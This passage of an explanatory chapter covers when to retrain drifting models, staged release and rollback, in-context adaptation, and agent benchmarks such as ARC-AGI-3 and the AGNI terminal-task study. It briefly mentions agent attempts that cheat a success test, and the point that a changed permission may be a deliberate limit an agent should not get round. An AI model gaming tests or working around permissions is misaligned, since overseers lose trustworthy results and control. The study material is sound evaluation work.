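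| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for this cause rather than the next |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Compare the records with an independent measurement | The sensor reports a wet floor, but an inspector finds it dry |
| Input change | Compare success rates for the same reading and route, before and after | Wet trips are more common, but success on wet and dry floors is the same |
| Rule change | Compare arrivals and step counts on the same route | Fewer parcels arrive, or trips take more steps |
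| Goal change | Ask the owner for the current prices and definition of success, then rescore old trips | The trips are the same, but the new scores favour another route |
| Missing variable | Group the results by time, weather, load and other facts the model doesn't receive | Failures cluster under some condition |

A goal change such as the cheaper step price may raise no alarm, so the owner has to tell the maintainer about it.

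Any conclusion that a rule has changed is provisional until the last check, because a missing variable can look the same. Suppose a robot with no moisture sensor crosses a bridge ten times a day, and its success rate has fallen to 0.69. If the bridge has decayed, most days should have around three failures. If instead the floor stays wet all day on half the days, dry days will usually have no failures and wet days about six. The average is the same in both cases, but a moisture sensor would help only in the second.

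## Choosing whether and when to retrain

Suppose an inspection confirms that the bridge now fails on half of all crossings. The delivery robot still crosses it and so loses 4 per delivery compared with the long route. Retraining would cost 1,000 and take 50 deliveries, during which the robot would keep crossing. If the bridge stays weak for D deliveries, retraining saves 4 × (D − 50), which exceeds the 1,000 cost only if D is above 300.

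Usually nobody knows D. If the chance of a repair before each delivery is 1 in 1,000, retraining saves about 3,800 on average and is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 200, retraining saves only about 620, which is less than it costs. Both figures assume the owner restores the old policy as soon as someone repairs the bridge. A retrained robot that kept taking the long route after the repair would lose 5 per delivery, so it is worth keeping a copy of the old policy.

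The saving from retraining depends on how much better a new policy would do under the present conditions, not on how far earnings have fallen. At a success rate of 0.8, for example, the robot earns less than before but should still cross, so retraining saves nothing. When the price per step falls to 0.1, the robot earns more than before but 0.4 less per delivery than it could, and retraining is worthwhile if the new price lasts more than 2,550 deliveries. The owner should also look for cheaper remedies, such as a rule that bars the robot from the bridge, which would achieve as much as retraining here at almost no cost.

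### Forecasting the errors of future models

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend this comparison to a series of decisions. New data arrive in each period, and each time the owner can retrain the model or keep it. Let N be the number of predictions per period, e the cost of an error and c the cost of retraining. Over T periods, the total cost is

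eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in the T periods), where α = c/(eN)

The ratio α expresses the cost of retraining as an error rate. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, each error costs $50 and retraining costs $100,000, then α = 0.2. Retraining once costs as much as an error rate 20 percentage points higher for one month, or 2 points higher for ten months.

Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate, on any period's data, between models trained in consecutive periods. For the lender over 12 months, with L = 0.004, the limit is four retrainings.

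The limit is loose, and this lender should not retrain at all. A model trained in month 6 is at most 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points better than the original. Over its seven months of use, it would save at most 7 × 2.4 = 16.8 points, which is less than the cost of 20. Retraining in any other month would save no more, and a second retraining would add even less.

When retraining might be worthwhile, the owner needs to know the error rates of models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast them with a method called UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster):

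1. Train a model on each of several past periods, and measure its error in that period and every later one.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts these error rates from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted.
3. Use the regression to forecast the errors of the current model and of possible future ones, with a probability distribution around each forecast.
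4. Estimate the distribution of total future cost with and without retraining now. Retrain if doing so gives the lower 95th percentile.

The last step guards against noisy forecasts by comparing bad outcomes instead of average ones. In a separate test, this worked better than treating the forecasts as certain.

The researchers tested UPF on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. Averaged over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the datasets. Its lead ranged from less than 0.1% on fake reviews to 18% on wildlife photographs. On flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better.

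| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarms | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The ADWIN detector triggers the same number of retrainings regardless of cost. UPF retrains more often when retraining is cheap, but still less than half as often as would have been best.

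UPF needs correct answers for recent data, and it depends on the future resembling the past in some regular way. Its main tests used about seven past periods, which may be enough to estimate how fast models age, but those periods contain no information about a bridge that suddenly decays. An imprecise α matters less, since UPF's performance changed little when the researchers deliberately gave it a wrong value.

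### Fixed schedules and alarms

Most owners use simpler rules. Dasari compared three of them, along with never retraining, in 3,933 simulated runs. The first rule retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the third when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. The runs used synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loan data. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and every new model took effect only after a delay.

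In runs where the model also made a small update after every case, the choice of rule made no practical difference. On the synthetic data, accuracy after the change was about 77% with all three rules and also without retraining. None of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for practical importance, which was a difference of more than 2 percentage points and at least a moderate effect size. On the loans, retraining on a schedule was slightly less accurate than never retraining (70.2% compared with 71.5%), because each new model learned from a small recent sample and lost what the old one had learned.

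The rule mattered a lot when the model stayed frozen between retrainings. The next table gives the accuracy on the synthetic data after the change.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarms | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

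Under abrupt and gradual change, the fixed schedule clearly outperformed the rules that react to errors. Those rules did better only under recurring change, where the data switched between two patterns every 1,000 cases and a schedule could match the switches only by luck. Even then, the threshold rule's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The design of the experiment explains part of the schedule's success. The change came halfway through a stream of known length, so an evenly spaced schedule always had about half its retrainings left. The threshold rule often had none left because it triggered retraining too easily. Its threshold was an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases, only about one standard error above the model's normal rate of 23.8% on the synthetic data, so chance alone would often trigger it. When new models took effect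 quickly, the rule used up all its retrainings before the change.

A longer delay raised the threshold rule's accuracy after an abrupt change from 49% to 72%. The rule couldn't start another retraining while one was in progress, so it still had some of its retraining budget left when the change came. An owner could get the same benefit by setting a stricter threshold or reserving part of the budget. Dasari's results are therefore better evidence against badly tuned alarms than against alarms in general.

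A retraining schedule can also fail if new models take too long to deploy. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 cases, but 520 cases passed before a new model was trained and deployed. Every second retraining had to be skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 allowed retrainings took place. The owner can avoid this by making the interval longer than the delay.

Dasari's experiments used only a linear classifier, for which small updates and full retraining lead to similar models. A deep network may adapt less easily through small updates, and constant updates can erase its earlier skills. The experiments also supplied each correct answer immediately. Dasari expects delayed answers to make the two reactive rules worse. Delays would also slow the continuous updates, which need the same answers. The finding that continuous updates make the retraining rule irrelevant is therefore untested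 for a lender who waits a year to learn of a default.

### Staged release and rollback

Retraining can make a model worse, for example when the new training data are too few or corrupted. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues built therefore has two other responses, which are to alert a person and to roll back to the previous model. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
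2. Correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of a training window that begins at the estimated time of the change.
3. The model's recent accuracy is lower than its accuracy before the change by at least a set margin.

If the detector raises an alarm but one of the other conditions fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. The third condition measures how much accuracy the current model has lost, which can differ from how much a new model would regain. The system checks the new model's actual benefit during a staged release (a canary deployment).

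In the first stage, the new model handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have labels. It then handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. To become permanent, the new model has to be right in enough of the cases where exactly one of the two models is right. If there are 100 such cases, it has to be right in at least 55 of them.

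The system rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the system waits before it retrains, though a severe loss of accuracy can end the wait early. After a rollback for corrupted inputs, it waits until 200 cases in a row have passed its input checks or a time limit expires.

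In the main experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late and the training window was 2,700 cases long. A full cycle took about 6,390 cases, with 2,690 to collect enough labels and 3,700 for the staged release. The system can't finish adapting if the next change comes sooner than that. When the penalty for retraining was set low, the system beat retraining at every ADWIN alarm on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart. On the four streams where changes were too close together, it did worse on three and about the same on one.

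Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that the full system would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies. They tested this on eight real streams and five with artificial changes. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for one retraining equaled the loss from one wrong prediction, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every ADWIN alarm had the highest average score on each stream.

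That price is unrealistically low for many uses. Each retraining costs the lender as much as 2,000 errors. At higher prices, the full system beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and never retraining) on four streams, but only within a certain price range on each. On forest-cover data, the range was 146 to 1,706 errors per retraining. The other three streams had artificial changes, and one of them reused the forest data, so this is limited evidence of an advantage in practice.

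A simpler rule used nearly the same test as the robot's owner. After an ADWIN alarm, it multiplied the estimated loss of accuracy by the average number of cases between alarms, with a minimum of 2,700, and retrained only if the result was at least the number of errors assigned to each retraining. When that number was one or ten, the rule beat the full system on 10 of 13 streams. When it was 1,000, the full system did better on five streams and worse on seven. The rule's main weakness is that it estimates only crudely how long the benefit of retraining will last. At the highest number of errors per retraining, it stopped almost all retraining on two streams, and accuracy collapsed.

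The full system avoided many unnecessary retrainings. Over 30 runs on one stream with an artificial abrupt change, it retrained 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for alarm-triggered retraining. But it also delayed or blocked useful updates. When the score penalized each retraining as much as one error, removing the staged release raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

Whether a staged release is worthwhile for the delivery robot depends on how often updates are faulty. Suppose the results of deliveries arrive only after 100 further deliveries, and a staged release uses the new policy for one delivery in five until then. If the new policy is good, staging forgoes 4 on each of the other 80 deliveries, or 320 in total. If the new policy is faulty and earns −14 per delivery instead of 2, an immediate full release loses 1,600 before anyone notices, while a staged one loses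 320, so staging saves 1,280. Staging is therefore worthwhile if more than one update in five is faulty.

If results arrived immediately, the owner could stop a faulty policy after a few deliveries in either case, and staging would save little. Staging is more valuable when an error can do lasting damage, for example by dropping the robot into the river. Sadeghian and colleagues scored every error equally, so their experiments don't cover that case.

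### How much old data to keep

The owner also has to choose which data to retrain on. Recent data describe the present better, but a small sample is noisy. Suppose the model estimates a quantity that moves steadily by v per step, by averaging the last w observations. Each observation has a noise variance of s², so the average has a variance of s²/w. The observations are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about vw/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

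s²/w + (vw/2)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −s²/w² + v²w/2 = 0, and so the best window is

w = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

For example, suppose the bridge's success rate is near one half and falls by 0.001 with each crossing. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then s = 0.5, and the best window is about 79 crossings.

| Window | Typical noise | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
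| 20 | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.112 |
| 79 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.202 |

The best window depends only weakly on the speed of drift. If the bridge decayed eight times as fast, the window would shrink to a quarter of its length, or about 20 crossings. Models with more parameters to fit need longer windows. In linear regression, the noise term grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with 1,000 weights needs a window roughly ten times as long as the one for a simple average.

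A lag of 0.04 does little harm here. Ignoring noise, the robot would leave the decaying bridge about 40 crossings too late, but the two routes have nearly the same value around that point, so the delay would lose only about 16 in total value. Waiting for good evidence is therefore reasonable when a bridge decays slowly, whereas after a sudden drop to 0.5, every delivery over it loses 4.

After a sudden change, the best window usually begins at the change. Suppose the robot has made ten crossings since the success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.5. Estimating the new rate from those ten alone gives a typical error of 0.16, and adding ten older crossings raises the error to 0.24. But if the rate had fallen only from 0.55 to 0.5, adding the older crossings would reduce the error from 0.16 to 0.11. Old data are also worth storing when conditions recur, since last winter's crossings may be the best guide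 to this winter's.

### Regret in a changing environment

The same trade-off determines how well an agent can do over a long period. With the best window, the typical error of the estimate is proportional to s^(2/3) v^(1/3). Suppose that each decision loses an amount proportional to this error. Over T decisions, the environment changes by a total of Δ = vT, so the total loss is proportional to

T × (Δ/T)^(1/3) = Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3)

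Guarantees for reinforcement learning in changing environments can have the same form. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite an algorithm by Mao and colleagues whose total regret grows no faster than

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, T the total number of time steps over all episodes and Δ a measure of the total change in the environment.

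If the total change Δ is limited, the upper limit on average regret per time step shrinks toward zero as the number of time steps T grows. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and the limit does not approach zero. It halves if the environment changes one-eighth as fast. The formula covers the worst case, so an agent may do much better, especially when most changes leave its best actions the same.

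### The cost of updating a plan

An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still work out how to respond. For the two-route robot, this takes one comparison. But in a large environment, a single change can alter the best action in almost every state, so an agent that stores its policy as a table may have to rewrite most of the table.

Papadimitriou and Peng asked whether an agent could avoid this by keeping only an up-to-date estimate of the best total reward from its starting state. They considered the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. Their main theorem is that, in the worst case, the average time per change over a long series of such changes must be almost proportional to S × A × H, the size of the whole problem. This holds even if the estimate only has to distinguish a best reward of at least H/4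 from one of at most H/100. The theorem assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

In a simplified version of the proof, a robot chooses one of n vans, and each van drives to a random door from its own list. Every morning a different set of doors is open, and the robot earns a reward if its van reaches an open one. The best achievable reward then measures how well the best-matching van's list fits that morning's open doors.

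There are few doors compared with vans, so changing which doors are open takes only a few updates. If updates were fast, one could use far fewer than n² steps to go through n mornings and find out whether any van's list ever included all the open doors. An earlier theorem rules this out if SETH is true. Papadimitriou and Peng then give the robot repeated attempts, which turns a small difference in reward into a large one.

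Adding an action is easier. One algorithm takes an average time of about H⁵/ε³ per addition, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error in the estimate. This time does not depend on the number of states. A new action can never lower the best achievable reward, so estimates only go up, and the algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/(4H). No estimate can exceed H, so each can rise by this much at most 4H²/ε times. For 14 steps and a permitted error of 1, the formula gives more than 500,000 operations, so the method is useful only when the number of states is very large.

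Going by these guarantees, it is easier to add a third road to a plan than to correct the plan after a bridge decays. The proof that other changes are hard assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), but the algorithm for additions does not.

### The refutation of SETH

SETH is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no single percentage reduction in that exponent is possible for all k. Papadimitriou and Peng called the conjecture widely accepted when they published their theorem.

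In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published much faster algorithms for satisfiability (SAT) problems. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method discovered by an internal Claude model, with a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. This refutes both the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) and the weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation of ETH that followed within a month.

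Papadimitriou and Peng's argument that SETH implies slow updates is still valid, but because SETH is false, it no longer proves that updates must be slow. Fast updates may still be impossible. Fortnow points out that a refuted hypothesis can have true consequences, and the new algorithms do not by themselves provide a faster way to update a plan.

Other conjectures have survived, but none automatically restores the theorem. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open. It concerns searching two lists of vectors for a pair, one from each list, that have no 1 in the same position, and it states that one can't do much better than checking all pairs. This resembles the problem of vans and doors, but Papadimitriou and Peng's proof starts from a result that assumes SETH, so someone would have to find a new proof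 that starts from the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose basing hardness results on the older Satisfiability Hypothesis instead. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. That claim is too weak for this purpose, because even an algorithm that solved the problem of vans and doors in time proportional to n would yield, through the known reduction, only a k-SAT algorithm that takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n variables, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows.

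Papadimitriou and Peng took their theorem as a reason to restart learning from scratch once further exploration after a change brings little benefit. That may still be good advice, but it now depends on how long it takes to update the model and how long it takes to restart it, both of which the owner can measure.

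## Adapting during a task without retraining

Retraining the delivery robot would take 50 deliveries, during which it would keep crossing a bridge that fails half the time. In-context adaptation leaves the weights fixed, so it can begin with the next delivery. A language model, for example, chooses each action based on all the text in its context. If the surrounding software adds the line "crossing failed at 9:10" to that context, the model may choose a different route.

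Suppose the robot enters a building with a lift whose three buttons have no labels. An agent that adapts in context goes through a cycle:

1. It gathers evidence by pressing the left button.
2. It records that the lift went from floor 1 to floor 2.
3. It forms a hypothesis, such as "the left button goes up one floor".
4. It acts on the hypothesis by pressing the button again, expecting to reach floor 3.
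5. It compares the result with the prediction. If the lift returns to floor 1, it revises the hypothesis, perhaps to "the left button switches between floors 1 and 2".

A context can hold only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task also needs notes or summaries, which may leave out something important.

### Unknown rules and lapsed rules

The robot starts with no rule for the lift, so everything it observes is useful, but when a known rule stops holding, its earlier observations become misleading. Suppose it has recorded 48 successes in 50 crossings, and overnight the bridge decays so that every other crossing fails. If the robot estimates the success rate from all its crossings together, the estimate stays above the break-even rate of 0.7 for about 60 more crossings. It loses 4 on each, or about 250 in total. A robot with no record would have a fairly good estimate much sooner.

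The experienced robot can do better if it allows that its record may be out of date. Suppose it starts each morning with a 1% chance that the bridge has decayed overnight, lowering the chance of a successful crossing to 0.5. A failure is ten times as likely on a decayed bridge as on a sound one, so each failure multiplies the odds of decay by 10. Each success multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. If every other crossing fails, beginning with the first, the chance of decay is 9% after the first failure, 35% after the second and 74% after the third. The long route is better once this chance exceeds 56%, so the robot switches after five crossings. This works only because the robot's memory of the morning's crossings differs depending on whether the bridge is sound or decayed, as the theorem of Yamin and colleagues requires.

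An agent that learns unknown rules well may still be slow to notice that a known rule no longer applies. Different tests measure the two abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that test whether an agent can learn unknown rules. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols that could reveal this. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

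*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the design, defines a score that rewards learning from few actions. If a good human player completes a level in h actions and the agent needs a actions, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more than early ones.

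The human figure h comes from members of the public who were playing the game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

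In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on the 55 semi-private games, which developers can't see. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed, based on 160 recorded attempts. The models often identified what an action did but not how to use it to win. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six actions how to rotate a container and how to pour paint from it, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also misidentified games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

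Success could also mislead the models. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this error, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered from its mistake. In terms of the cycle above, it had acted on a hypothesis and succeeded without checking whether the hypothesis explained the success.

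### Preserving the model's reasoning

Part of the problem was the test software. Reasoning models write private working before each reply. OpenAI found that the official test software discarded this working after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private working and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

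In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra showed a much larger difference between two setups on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the other setup preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores for both.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
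| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and games were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model could keep from one turn to the next. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort as at the highest. Without it, extra effort helped a lot, presumably because the model had to work out its conclusions again each turn, although it did better with reasoning turned off than at low effort. Plausibly, a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the standard setup keeps.

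Astra's notes were already detailed, with object positions, unfinished plans and a shorthand for sequences of moves. But notes tend to contain conclusions, while the reasoning behind them also includes the alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. If the robot writes only "avoid the bridge", it can't tell later whether the reason was a wet floor that has since dried.

Something besides memory also improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with both settings on, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games. The two settings also changed together in Astra's test, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

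Other developers' models have since reached similar scores. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to November 20, 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't describe the setup, but GPT-6's 99.95% suggests that the highest scores come from runs with preserved reasoning. Smaller models score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

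Training aimed at this kind of game may explain some of the progress. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain and that targeted training data and reinforcement learning were plausible factors. The designers tried to limit this effect by making the private games different from the public ones.

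ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, a player can learn what a button does in a given situation by pressing it once, whereas crossing a bridge once gives little evidence of whether its success rate is 0.95 or 0.5. The games also have an undo action, but a robot can't undo a fall into the river. The rules of a game do not lapse without warning, so a perfect score is no evidence that a model would notice if they did.

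### Learn2Play Bench

Agents succeed less completely in a second test of learning unknown rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier rounds.

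Li and colleagues tested eleven models, all using OpenCode, a general-purpose program for coding agents. On a normalised scale, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, and its best rounds averaged 80.1. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, scored 56.1 and 76.2. The weakest model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 22.3 and 34.0. Qwen 3.8 Max improved most from its first rounds to its last, by 25.2 points.

The researchers report that the best human players beat all the agents, with an average best round of 84.3. This comparison favours the humans because it picks the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game but averages each agent's attempts. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1, below both Opus 5.5 and Astra. The gap also narrowed when Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, its developer's own software, instead of OpenCode, which raised its score from 74.5 to 81.8.

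In the records, the top three humans set a new personal best in the round after a bad one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents were more likely to repeat a strategy that had partly worked.

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues varied what an agent keeps from one round to the next. The "gain" columns show the improvement from the first rounds to the last.

| Carried into the next round | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, gain |
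|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier rounds | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Instructions rewritten after each round (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both needed some memory to improve. Complete records were at least as good as the alternatives for Kimi K3 but not for Opus 5, so these results don't show that summaries are worse in general. But a summary can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one combination failed, and EvoTest then added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with complete records could have seen that it had never tried those combinations.

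Knowing a rule was sometimes not enough either. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it filled the rooms greedily and left no safe room for a later guest. In the next round, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout between rounds but keep the same underlying rule. The researchers compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round in the unchanging versions and by 2.2 in the changing ones. Opus 5's improvement per round fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. Some agents had remembered what worked but not why, and kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

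### Breaking one assumption at a time

To test whether agents notice that something they rely on has changed, researchers first have to find out what an agent relies on. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated this for agents that work in a terminal, a program in which users type commands to a computer. Their system, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 in every role and builds each test as follows:

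1. A solver attempts an ordinary task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyst model reads the attempts and lists the unstated assumptions behind them, for example that a directory is writable or that a file uses a common text encoding.
3. AGNI changes the environment so that one assumption no longer holds. The instruction and the success test stay the same.
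4. It checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
5. The solver attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt shows signs of adapting to the change, and no attempt tries to cheat the success test.

In one task, the agent must count log lines that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly. In one attempt, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

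Singh and colleagues define three measures. Let P_base be the success rate on the original tasks, P_novel the rate on the changed tasks, and P_disc the rate on the changed tasks when the instruction states what has changed but not how to respond. Then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

share recovered = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

They tested seven models on three sets of tasks. The next table gives the success rates on the largest set, which has 140 pairs of tasks derived from the Endless Terminals collection.

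| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

The average gaps on the other two sets were 26.0 and 16.5 points. Success on ordinary tasks poorly predicted adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below them on the changed ones.

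These figures show what happens when a change breaks something the agent uses, not how often such changes occur. They may also favour GPT-5.5, since AGNI discarded every changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved. The study used an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 and none of the models that later came close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap could be much smaller for the newest models.

A changed permission may be a deliberate limit, so completing the task does not by itself prove that an agent adapted well.

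### From noticing a change to revising the plan

When the instruction described the change, the models recovered 71.7% of their lost performance on average, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss was therefore due to the difficulty of working out what had changed, and the rest to completing the task even with that knowledge.

The agents may have noticed the evidence. A GPT-5.5 judge read each attempt at the changed tasks and recorded how far the agent got.

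| Share of attempts in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Once GPT-5.5 had recognised a change, it nearly always revised its strategy, whereas Grok-4.20 did so only about 59% of the time. Weaker models more often retried the approach that had just failed. In one task, a command for starting a server in the background no longer worked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified the command as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying variations that used the blocked command and never got the server running.

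The labels are somewhat uncertain because the judge, GPT-5.5, graded its own attempts among others. But GPT-5.5 also had a much higher success rate than Grok-4.20 on the changed tasks, as measured by fixed test scripts.

More reasoning usually helped, but not always. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

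### Training agents to adapt in context

Singh and colleagues also tried to improve adaptation by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before the test. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards completed tasks. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The table gives success rates on new tasks from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
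|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Same as above, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

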